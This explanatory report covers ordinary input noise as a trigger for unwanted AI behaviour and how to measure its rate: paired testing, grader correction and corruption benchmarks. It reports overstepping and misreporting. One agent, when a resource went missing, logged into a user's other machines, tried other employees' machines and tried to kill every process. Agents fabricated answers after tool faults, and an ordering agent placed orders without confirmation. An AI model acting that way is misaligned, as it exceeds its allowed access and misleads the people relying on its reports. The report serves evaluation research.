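# Ordinary input noise as a trigger for off-policy model behaviour, and how to measure its rate

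## What ordinary input noise is, and why safety training may not cover it

Natural noise is damage to an AI system's input that arises in ordinary use, without anyone intending to mislead the model. In a well-known case from late 2025, police in Utah described an AI-drafted incident report in which an officer turned into a frog. The software drafts reports from body camera recordings, and a film had been playing near the camera. According to the police, nobody had tampered with anything, and the software had included the film's soundtrack in its account of the incident.

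### The Utah police report

FOX 13 News' *Ribbit ribbit! Artificial Intelligence programs used by Heber City police claim officer...* places the report in Heber City and identifies the film as *The Princess and the Frog* and the program as Draft One, made by the body camera company Axon. The station first ran the story on 19 December 2025, according to Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog Is Making Utah Streets 'Safer'*. The motoring site MotorBiscuit instead reports that officers staged a traffic stop for the reporters and that the frog came from that recording. FOX 13's text contradicts this, and MotorBiscuit probably confused two events. The FOX 13 reporter did watch a mock stop, but it was a demonstration of a rival program, Code Four, and Techdirt noted that the resulting report did not describe anyone turning into a Disney character.

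Accounts also differ on which department had a frog report, and this discrepancy is harder to explain. In late October, before Heber City began its own trial of the software, its police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council about a frog report from a different Utah department, West Jordan. In Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), Sever recalls that a magic book also appeared and granted wishes, and that the film was something like "Harry Potter". Either two departments had frog reports within a few weeks, or retellings moved a single story to Heber City, and the published accounts do not settle which. Later versions, such as Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog*, rely on FOX 13 and add no independent evidence.

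The first draft would help to check this, but it probably no longer exists. The digital rights group EFF found in 2025 that Draft One does not save its first draft, and that the text disappears when the officer closes the window. The accounts also don't mention anyone running the same recording again with the film removed. The film's role therefore rests on the officers' explanation, which is believable given how the software works. Speech recognition first turns the recording into text, and a language model then writes a narrative from that text. The civil liberties group ACLU (2024) pointed out that either stage can introduce false details, and garbled audio adds errors of its own. Draft One does not process the video, so it could not use footage of a television to correct the mistake.

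*Cops are using AI to write reports, and it's changing how they respond to crimes* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) reports that police in Fort Collins, Colorado, also had trouble with noise: Draft One worked poorly in the city's bar district. A later ACLU article cites customer reports of worse results in loud places and when unrelated talk, such as radio chatter, breaks in. These accounts don't measure the effect of noise. The ACLU article also describes a study in which 92 senior officers, who could not tell which reports were AI-assisted, rated those reports as less accurate than the others. The article gives no separate figure for noisy recordings, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from noise.

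A frog in a police report is also an easy error to catch. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a Draft One report that said a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, although the woman had said on the recording that there were no threats. An officer found the error while testing the tool on a past case. The paper does not give noise as the cause, but the error is plausible enough that a reader would have to check the footage to find it. Axon offers a setting that plants obvious errors in drafts to make officers read them, but Park Record reported that Heber City had it switched off. Even switched on, it would test whether someone had read the draft, not whether they had compared it with the recording.

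So the anecdotes that reach the news are probably a skewed sample, and there are few records from which to build a better one. EFF learned that the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could find more than 3,000 Draft One reports from about four months. That total could be the denominator of an error rate, but without the first drafts there is no count of errors. Heber City police were still drafting reports with AI in May 2026, according to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026).

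### Kinds of natural noise

Sound is only one way in. Natural noise also reaches models through pictures, typing, shortened conversations and software tools:

- Sound: a television talks over the person at the microphone. Silence can cause trouble too, since some speech models write text over it.
- Image: a phone photograph of a prescription, taken in bad light, blurs the decimal point in the dose.
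- Typed text: a user in a hurry types "now" for "not".
- Missing context: software shortens a long conversation to save space, and an early rule, such as "do not email the client", drops out.
- Faulty tool results: an agent, meaning a model that acts through other software, looks up a customer. The connection fails and the tool returns an empty list, exactly as it would if the customer did not exist.

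Some of this damage is visible in the input, like the blur in a photograph, but some is not. An empty list returned by mistake looks like a valid answer, and a conversation that has lost a rule looks like one that never had it.

### Natural noise and attacks

Attackers also alter inputs, often in the same ways as natural noise, by adding sound, changing pixels or using strange spellings. But attackers search for the worst input available, trying many alterations and keeping the ones that work, whereas natural noise isn't selected for its effect on the model.

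Testing for attacks and testing for natural noise therefore require different measurements. Let f(x, d) be 1 if the model fails on input x with damage d, and 0 otherwise. Testing for attacks means finding the maximum of f over all the damage an attacker could apply. Testing for natural noise means estimating the average of f over the damage that ordinary users send, weighting each kind by how often it occurs. Suppose one pattern of static in a million makes a model ignore a safety rule. A patient attacker finds that pattern and succeeds every time, so the maximum is 1. The average failure rate for users with static on the line is one in a million.

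A high success rate for attacks therefore cannot be used as the failure rate in ordinary use, and a model that rarely fails in use may still be vulnerable to attack. However, if no damage in some set can cause a failure, natural noise from that set cannot either. Testers can rarely search a whole set, though, and many attack tests include only very small changes, which excludes noise such as a film soundtrack.

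A model can behave in unwanted ways without an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for a model that took speech directly as input, describes rare cases in testing where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI did not link these cases to noise. It added a separate program that ends the conversation when the model's voice differs from the approved ones.

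A hostile request can also contain natural noise, as when someone in a noisy café asks for forbidden instructions. An evaluator has to record the hostility and the noise separately, or a result about misuse will be mistaken for one about noise.

### Safety training and distribution shift

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, using an enormous collection of it. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including harmful ones. Safety training comes afterwards and relies mainly on examples and feedback. Developers supply example conversations with good replies, such as a refusal to help with a burglary, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make such replies more probable. For feedback, the model produces its own replies, people or other models score them, and developers adjust the model further to favour the kinds of replies that scored well. A helpful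 burglary plan gets a low score.

Safety training adjusts the model on a finite set of conversations and doesn't give it a rule to look up. Most of these conversations are clean, with complete sentences and working tools. For other inputs, developers depend on generalisation, the tendency of adjustments made for some inputs to affect similar ones in the same way.

Safety training in text can carry over well to speech. When OpenAI turned its written safety tests for GPT-4o into speech, the model avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time, against 95% in writing. But the test speech was synthetic, and OpenAI warned that it might miss background noise and people talking over one another. OpenAI also reported anecdotal evidence that poor recordings, background noise, echoes and interruptions (including unintentional ones) weakened the model's safety behaviour. It gave no figures, and it listed the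 problem among those whose remedies were "nascent or still in development". This is direct but weak evidence that ordinary noise can affect safety behaviour, and it dates from 2024 and concerns a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

This problem is an example of distribution shift, which means that some inputs occur more or less often in use than in training. Training reduces the average error across the training inputs, and failures on rare inputs barely affect that average. Suppose overlapping voices occur in 1 of every 100,000 training conversations. Failing on all of them adds only 0.001 percentage points to a model's average failure rate, so training puts almost no pressure on the model to correct the fault. If overlapping voices occur in 1 of every 100 conversations in use, the same fault adds 1 percentage point to the failure rate there.

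Noise can also change which reply is correct. A good assistant reads out the dose on a legible prescription, but if the decimal point is blurred, it tells the user that the dose is unreadable. Training mainly on clean inputs gives a model a lot of practice at reading out doses and perhaps very little at declining to guess.

Web text is full of misspellings and broken formatting, so a large model is trained on plenty of damaged input before safety training begins. This probably helps with comprehension, but it is less clear that it helps with conduct, because damaged input in situations where safety is at stake may be rare in both pretraining and safety training.

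The same kind of gap appears in long conversations, even without noise. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) addressed the limits of ChatGPT's safeguards for people in crisis. The news article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes OpenAI's admission that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that breaches its safeguards many messages later. The Decoder later reported that, by OpenAI's figures, an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. Developers can evidently extend safety training to cover a gap once they know about it, but they may not know about the gaps that natural noise exposes.

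### Off-policy behaviour and what noise can lead to

In this report, "off-policy behaviour" means a model's behaviour in situations that its safety training did not cover, so the training gives little assurance about it. "Policy" does not refer to a company's rules here. Off-policy behaviour is not necessarily bad, because a model may handle a situation well without having been trained for it. Coverage is a matter of degree, and outside evaluators seldom see the training data, so they have to infer coverage from what the model does.

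"Off-policy" has an older and narrower meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which models learn from scores. There, a policy is a model's way of choosing its next action, and off-policy data comes from a different model than the one being trained or tested. Training a new model on an old model's transcripts is therefore off-policy even if the transcripts are clean, and so is testing a new model on conversations that an older one partly wrote.

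When noise does affect a model, the mildest result is often lower accuracy. The frog is an example, because the report was wrong but the software still did its intended job. Another possible result is a safe stop, in which the model gives up and hands the problem back to a person, which loses little but time. The result that matters most for safety is conduct the developer would not have approved, such as going around a restriction or acting on systems outside the task.

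OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction in their environment. A newer model, built to work alone for long periods, often kept trying and sometimes took unapproved actions. In one session, a computing resource that had been available was missing, and the model began logging in to the user's other machines. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. In another session, every command hung, and the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but that command timed out before it ran.

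OpenAI judged both incidents low severity, and it does not claim that the missing resource or the hung commands caused them. Both came from a replay of a small set of environments where the model had already misbehaved, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. They do suggest that what happens after a fault depends partly on the model. A broken tool that stops one agent may lead a more persistent one to try another way to finish the task, and a test that scores only task completion could count that workaround as a success.

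Even very low failure rates matter for a service that handles a billion messages a day. Suppose that 2% of the messages contain natural noise, and that the model does something its developer would not have approved in 1 of every 100,000 noisy messages. This second figure is a conditional rate, meaning the rate of failure when noise is present. It implies 200 failures a day among 20 million noisy messages. If clean messages never triggered the same failure, the overall rate would be 1 in 5 million. If 10% of messages were noisy instead, there would be 1,000 failures a day with no change in the model. A laboratory that tested 10,000 noisy messages before release would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

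## Deciding what counts as a failure, and how to count it

A figure such as 200 failures a day depends on what the tester counts as a failure. Noisy inputs lead to outcomes of very different seriousness, and each needs its own count. Consider an assistant that reads photographed prescriptions and can order the medicine:

- Correct: the photograph is creased but legible, and the assistant reads out the right dose.
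- Honest failure: blur hides the decimal point, and the assistant says so and asks for another photograph.
- Needless refusal: the dose is legible despite the crease, but the assistant declines to read it.
- Silent failure: blur hides the decimal point in "0.5 mg", and the assistant reports 5 mg as if nothing were wrong.
- Harmful compliance: a user asks, with several misspellings, for help forging a prescription, and the assistant helps.
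- Unauthorised action: the assistant can't read the dose, so it opens another patient's record to look for clues.

A single run can contain two of these outcomes. The assistant might admit that the dose is unreadable but order the medicine anyway. If the tester counts each run only under its most serious outcome, the class percentages add up to 100% and an unauthorised order is counted even when the reply is honest. The tester therefore has to grade the log of actions as well as the final message.

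The classes should also cover mistakes in opposite directions. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand and needs the customer's confirmation before placing one. At first, the agent sometimes placed orders without a clear confirmation, which is an unauthorised action. After a fix, it sometimes failed to place orders that customers had explicitly confirmed, which is closer to a needless refusal. If the study had counted only unauthorised orders, the fix would have seemed to have no downside.

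Published studies tend to use fewer classes. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which presents a test of factual questions, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke agents' software tools and sorted the results into correct, fabricated and honest failure. Their "honest failure" class is broader than the one in this report because it includes runs that end with no answer.

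### What an accuracy score hides

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, so it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate, at 24% against 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini also makes almost three times as many errors. It answers 75% of the questions wrongly and declines 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 26% wrongly and declines 52%.

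*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that post, argues that right-or-wrong grading also encourages this behaviour. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting uncertainty earns nothing.

Accuracy is an even worse measure of failure when inputs are damaged, because noise could turn every honest failure into a silent one without changing the score. Lucky guesses also count as correct, such as when the assistant guesses 0.5 mg from an unreadable photograph and the guess matches the answer key.

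Before the test, someone should record whether a careful person could still recover the answer from each damaged input. Otherwise the tester may blame the model when the noise has destroyed information it needed. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, imitated a dictation tool that compresses a spoken question before sending it. Accuracy fell by 24.1% relative to the clean questions. When they kept only the questions whose meaning an AI judge considered unchanged, the fall was 14.9%. Going by the judge's labels, a good part of the apparent failure came from questions whose meaning had changed.

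### Running each input noisy and clean

A model that fails on 8% of noisy recordings might also fail on 7% of the same recordings without the noise. To measure how much the noise adds, a tester runs every input twice, once with the noise and once without it as a clean control. The excess failure rate is the failure rate on the noisy inputs minus the rate on their clean controls.

Using the same inputs in both conditions also makes the comparison more precise, because each question's difficulty affects both conditions and mostly cancels out. If the conditions used different questions, one set might be harder.

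One run in each condition is rarely enough, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Hu and colleagues set their models to always pick the most probable word, which should have removed the randomness. But when they scored the same clean items twice, 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong because of small differences in how the computer did the calculations. A tester who saw 7.5% of answers change after adding typing errors could easily have mistaken those errors for the cause.

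In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into agents' tools and checked whether each run ended in the same state as a clean run of the same task. Two clean runs matched only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs matched, a drop of about 4 points, which is within ordinary variation. Blaming the timeout for all of the roughly 40% that didn't match would therefore greatly overstate its effect. Of the four faults in the study, only the disappearance of a tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

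Repeated runs reduce this uncertainty. If input *i* fails in a share *nᵢ* of its noisy runs and a share *cᵢ* of its clean runs, then over *N* inputs

excess failure rate = (1/*N*) × Σ (*nᵢ* − *cᵢ*)

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, follows this design with three noisy and five clean runs of each scenario.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance variation in such an average. *D* is the variance from the choice of inputs, and *S* is the variance from the model's random outputs. With *K* runs per condition on each of *N* inputs, the variance of the estimate is about (*D* + *S*/*K*)/*N*. Repeated runs reduce only the *S* part, so eventually the tester needs more inputs instead. In Wang's example, which uses 164 programming questions and two models of middling ability, unpaired results must differ by about 11 percentage points before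 chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to one model under two conditions.

### Testing the difference

One clean and one noisy run per input give four possible results: both pass, both fail, only the noisy run fails (a break), or only the clean run fails (a fix). Random variation in the outputs often produces both breaks and fixes, so a tester who counts only breaks will find apparent harm from any kind of noise, and even when the two inputs are identical.

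McNemar's test uses both counts. Let *b* be the number of pairs that only the clean run passes, and *c* the number that only the noisy run passes. If the noise makes no difference, a change is as likely to go one way as the other, so *b* and *c* should be about equal. Pairs with the same result in both conditions carry no information about a difference, and the test ignores them. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual statistic:

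χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

If noise makes the model fail on 60 of 1,000 inputs and fixes its failures on 20 others, the excess failure rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4 percentage points. The statistic is 39²/80, or about 19, so chance is a very poor explanation. If noise instead breaks 340 and fixes 300, the excess is still 4 points, but the statistic is 39²/640, or about 2.4. The model's answers are so unstable in this second case that chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

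When there are few changes, an exact version works better. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes treating each change as a fair coin toss and calculating how often the tosses would come out at least this lopsided. Five breaks and no fixes, or the reverse, would happen 1 time in 16, and six and none 1 time in 32. So a tester looking for rare failures needs at least six changes to reach the usual 5% standard, and if there are only six, they must all be in the same direction.

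McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but repeated runs of the same recording are not. In that case, it is better to calculate one difference per input and test those differences. *EVA-Bench* does this by randomly flipping the signs of the differences 10,000 times and checking how often the resulting average is as large as the observed one.

### From conditional rates to an overall rate

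The paired test gives only conditional rates. To get the overall rate, a tester also has to know how common each kind of noise is:

overall rate = Σ (share of traffic × conditional rate)

The sum covers every kind of noise and clean traffic, so the shares add up to 100%. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, 17.3% of runs with a scheduled fault ended in a fabricated answer. If 2% of an agent's runs met such a fault in real use, a 17% conditional rate would add 0.02 × 17% = 0.34 percentage points to the overall rate, or 34 silent failures in every 10,000 runs.

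The 2% figure is invented. Most studies of noise measure the conditional rate carefully but not the share of traffic it applies to, so the overall rate can't be calculated. Some test sets are also hard by design. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the safety document for that model, warns that the error rates on one set of prompts do not represent average traffic, because OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly.

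Even the 17% needs care:

- It averages over faults with very different effects. Agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs with truncated data but in only 6.1% of runs with a locked database. If all the faults in the 2% were truncations, they would add 0.77% to the overall rate, and if all were locked databases, 0.12%.
- Not every fault took effect. In 118 of the 2,100 runs the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing. If none of those runs contained a fabrication, the rate among the remaining runs would be about 19%.
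- It is not an excess rate. If agents also fabricated answers in 3% of clean runs, the noise itself would account for 14 of the 17 points, and would add 0.28% to the overall rate.

Different kinds of noise can also occur together, as when a caller with a bad line reaches an agent with a broken tool. Adding up the separate rates would count that call twice, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects. *EVA-Bench* handles one such case by testing accents, background noise and the two together as three separate conditions.

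### Choosing a unit

Suppose a test of 200 conversations, each 50 messages long, finds 10 failures among the 10,000 messages, a rate of 0.1% per message. If the failures fall in ten different conversations, the rate per conversation is 5%, but if they all fall in one, it is 0.5%. Noise probably bunches failures together, because a bad microphone or a lost instruction affects everything after it. A tester therefore can't convert one rate into the other without knowing how the failures cluster.

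The share of traffic that is noisy must use the same unit as the conditional rate. If 2% of messages are noisy and the noise falls at random, about 64% of 50-message conversations contain at least one noisy message. Multiplying a failure rate per conversation by a noise share per message would give a result that is far too low.

It is natural to count failures per message for a chatbot that answers simple questions. For agents, it usually makes more sense to count them per session, since one missing rule can shape dozens of actions. For scanned documents, counting per file works well because one misread page can spoil a contract. Failures per hour is a more useful measure for a device that listens all day, because it may write text when nobody is speaking and there is no message to count.

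Zhang and colleagues had reviewers count recurring patterns of failure in one batch, and individual defects and whole conversations in another, so they did not combine the results into a single figure.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Few testers can afford to have people read 100,000 outputs, so the grader is often another AI model. Suppose the model under test fails once in 100,000 outputs, and the grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 good outputs. Among 100,000 outputs, the grader flags the one real failure and about 100 good outputs, so the measured failure rate is about 100 times the true one.

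If noise in the inputs doubles the false alarms, the grader flags about 201 outputs instead of 101, so the measured failure rate doubles although the model has not changed. Clean controls do not solve this, because comparing against them would show an excess failure rate of 100 in 100,000 when the true excess is zero. With enough data, that difference would be statistically significant under McNemar's test.

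Graders seem to behave differently on damaged or unusual text. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports that an AI grader of students' answers became less accurate when the answers contained typing errors or the mistakes software makes when reading scans. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), researchers rewrote model outputs in other styles without changing their meaning. When the outputs read like stories, one safety grader's rate of missed failures rose by 24 percentage points, while another grader raised more false alarms. This sensitivity to style matters even if the grader never sees the noisy input, because a model may answer a garbled question in a different style. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that detectors that read a model's internal state can also perform worse on ordinary misspellings.

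Audio graders can also miss distortion that people hear. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) distorted eight recordings of customer support calls. Human raters gave all eight a lower score for clarity. The AI grader lowered its clarity score for none of them, so a tester who relied on that score would have missed the damage. It did mark down four for unnatural speech, which the human raters did not do. The study used only eight recordings and rated sound quality rather than safety.

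### Correcting and checking the grader

If the grader's error rates are known, a standard formula can correct for them. Let *t* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the grader catches and *f* its false-alarm rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the relationship, which in these terms is

measured rate = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

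and therefore *t* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate *s* and *f* from a sample of outputs that people have also graded, and calculate a margin of error that allows for the size of both samples.

The tester should estimate *s* and *f* separately for noisy and clean inputs. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined the effect of using one set of grader error rates to compare two models. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had an *s* − *f* of about 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, using shared error rates made the better model look worse, with a margin of error that excluded the true difference. Fiedler compared models, but the same arithmetic applies to comparing noisy and clean inputs.

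The correction is unreliable for rare failures. In the example above, people could check 10,000 good outputs and find about 10 false alarms, give or take 3. That margin of 3 in 10,000 is 30 times the true failure rate of 1 in 100,000. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) shows the effect of too few labels at much higher failure rates. One of its data sets had only three human-labelled examples of the error, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

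Where failures are rare, people should read the flagged outputs themselves. Reading a hundred or so flags from 100,000 outputs takes perhaps a day and removes most of the false alarms. It helps if the reviewers don't know which outputs came from noisy inputs. Kraishan also kept this information from an AI grader, and compared the grader's judgements with a person's. The two agreed in 86% of 92 cases on whether the agent had treated a result as a problem, but they agreed much less when the grader also had to say how the agent had reacted.

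Whenever possible, the test should have an answer that software can check, such as a known total or the final contents of a database. In the tool-fault study, two AI graders agreed on 94% of runs when they compared answers with known results, but on only 67% when they sorted runs by type of behaviour. Checking the log also works for many unauthorised actions, because it shows whether a confirmation came before an order.

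Reviewing only the flagged conversations cannot reveal failures that the grader missed. The coffee company's automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 defects in them. The formula is also useless when there are no flags, because it returns zero or less whatever the true failure rate is. The AI grader had noticed many of these problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty confirmations or shopping carts, but its form had no category for them, so it filed 113 under "brand voice". The check that could block a release did not read the form. The conversations were scripted and deliberately included many difficult cases, so the numbers are weak evidence about ordinary customers, but they show what can happen when a grader's categories leave out unauthorised actions.

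People can estimate how many failures a grader misses by reading a random sample of the outputs it didn't flag, but a sample small enough to read will seldom contain a very rare failure. Testers can also plant known failures among the outputs, some from noisy inputs and some from clean ones, and count how many the grader catches. Human reviewers need the same check. When two people independently reviewed 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common.

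## Choosing test noise: what corruption benchmarks measure and what they omit

The simplest way to get noisy inputs for a paired comparison is to damage clean ones. A corruption benchmark applies fixed kinds and strengths of damage to clean inputs, so each damaged example has its own clean control. However, the benchmark's designers choose the damage, and it may differ from the noise in ordinary users' inputs.

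### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which set the pattern for later work. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, at five strengths each, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard test in which a program names the main object in a picture. The damage falls into four groups: noise (such as the speckle in a photograph taken in low light), blur, weather, and digital damage such as heavy JPEG compression. A model has to name the object in all 75 versions without having trained on them.

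Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scaled each kind of damage by the errors of AlexNet, an image model from 2012. For damage of kind *c*,

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at strengths 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at strengths 1 to 5)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 results as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later and stronger model, scored 76.7, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on damaged images. Because the mCE is relative to AlexNet's errors, multiplying it by a share of traffic doesn't give a failure rate.

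Mean corruption error also mixes skill at the task with resistance to corruption. On clean images, ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%, a larger gap than on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error rate from its error rate on corrupted images, then divides the result by AlexNet's. By this measure, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNet models.

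Small technical choices, such as the file format, can change the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich distributed their images as lightly compressed JPEG files. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found that one model identified 57% of the objects correctly when they applied the strongest random noise in memory, but 10% when they used the compressed files. People can hardly tell the two sets of images apart. A tester who adds noise to files therefore has to save the clean controls in the same format, or the comparison will count the effect of compression as an effect of noise.

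### When the damage is no longer unfamiliar

ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar damage as long as they were trained on tidy photographs. Developers now train image models on huge web collections that include many blurred and badly compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found web images resembling each of ImageNet-C's four groups of damage. They argue that we can't tell from modern models' high scores on ImageNet-C whether the models cope with new damage or have simply seen this damage before. They also cite earlier work in which some training methods that seemed to make models robust helped only because they imitated ImageNet-C.

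Their replacement benchmark uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as covering a picture with stickers or rebuilding it from small photographs. One large model named 99.8% of the objects in clean pictures but only 24.6% under stickers. After extra training on the distortions it reached 67.4%, so the damaged pictures still contained much of the information it had failed to use. People also find these pictures hard. On most distortions, the best models matched or beat the best of nineteen volunteers who took the same test.

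A study of natural noise needs test inputs that users send and that are new to the model, and these two aims conflict. Tile mosaics can show how a model handles something it hasn't met, which bears on off-policy behaviour, but almost no user will send one. Users do send blurred photographs, but a model may have seen millions of them. A good result on blur is still good for those users, though it gives little assurance that the model will handle a new kind of damage.

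### Random noise and the nearest error

Ford and colleagues also connected random noise with deliberate attacks. Suppose a picture is a list of *n* numbers between 0 and 1, and noise adds to each number an independent random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The size of a change to the picture is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its numbers. Typical noise has a size of about σ√*n*. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a size of about 39.

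Now assume that the model's errors fill a half-space, meaning that a flat boundary separates all the pictures it gets right from all those it gets wrong. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. However many pixels there are, that part is a single normal random number with standard deviation σ. If the noise causes errors at a rate μ, the distance to the nearest error must be

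*d* = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is about −2.33, so *d* is 0.23. Random noise of length 39 causes an error once in a hundred tries because nearly all of it points in harmless directions. An attacker who puts the whole change in the harmful direction needs a change about 170 times smaller.

As errors in noise become rarer, the distance to them, *d*, grows slowly. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000, to one in a million, doubles *d* to 0.48.

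Real models don't have flat boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several image models, most distances were close to the formula's prediction. A photograph of a panda was one exception. The formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, but one search found an error at 0.189, and another, which accepted any wrong label, found one at 0.024.

A related theorem holds for a boundary of any shape. If μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is the distance from a noisy picture, not from the clean original.

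If a model that takes images or sound fails even rarely under random static, the developer should suspect that an attacker could find small changes that make it fail reliably. But unless the boundary of the error region is flat, the developer can't infer from an attacker's success that random noise will also cause failures. The nearby error may occupy such a tiny region that random noise almost never lands in it.

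The result applies poorly to language models that read text. A letter can't shift by 0.23, and a misspelling or a lost instruction isn't normally distributed noise. For sound, the calculation covers hiss but not a film playing in the background. It also assumes that the noise leaves the right answer unchanged, which is false when blur hides a decimal point. The result therefore gives no grounds for predicting how often typing errors will make a chatbot break a rule.

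Protection against one kind of corruption does not guarantee protection against another. Ford and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples helped a model withstand random noise and blur but cut its accuracy under the strongest contrast corruption from about 85% to 55%.

### Whether synthetic results carry over to natural ones

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) looked for this kind of carry-over in 204 models under 213 test conditions. They compared synthetic shifts, in which researchers alter existing pictures, with natural shifts, which use unaltered pictures from new sources. One natural test, ImageNetV2, used new photographs collected following the original ImageNet procedure.

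More accurate models usually do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues first removed that effect. They fitted a curve β that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on the standard one, and defined

effective robustness = actual accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

Taori and colleagues then asked whether models with good average accuracy on corrupted images also had high effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, so average accuracy under corruption accounted for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness. Accuracy on some individual corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, was a better predictor than the average, but none was consistently good. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped across several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. For text, they cite earlier research that likewise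 found limited transfer between artificial and natural one-word substitutions.

This is strong evidence against using an average corruption score as a general measure of reliability. It is weaker evidence about natural noise, because most pictures in ImageNetV2 are ordinary, undamaged photographs that are somewhat harder to classify. In particular, the correlation of 0.24 doesn't show whether artificial blur predicts failures on users' own blurred photographs.

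The models in that study are also old, and newer ones have improved a great deal on natural shifts. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a family of image models from Meta, compares its large model with the large version of DINOv2. Accuracy rose only from 89.7% to 90.2% on a cleaned-up version of the standard ImageNet test, but from 64.7% to 74.8% on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. Scores on the standard test may be too close to the ceiling to reflect the improvement. In any case, a tester can no longer assume that two models with equal scores on clean inputs will do equally well on difficult ones.

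### Recent benchmarks for speech

Speech benchmarks express the noise level as the ratio of speech power to noise power, in decibels. At 20 dB the speech is a hundred times as powerful as the noise, at 10 dB it is ten times as powerful, and at 0 dB the two are equal. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

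In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) assembled 114 scenarios, including street and household noise, echoes, distant microphones, accents and special effects. They report the word error rate and its rise over clean speech. Some scenarios are deliberate attacks, so an average for natural noise has to exclude them.

Models differ widely on such tests. On the noisy-speech test in *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of models that accept audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a word error rate of 3.9%, while an early preview of GPT-4o Audio had 82.2% and a second preview, from two months later, had 45.1%. The GPT-4o errors may not all come from misrecognized speech, since a chat model that replies to the speaker instead of transcribing would also have a high error rate.

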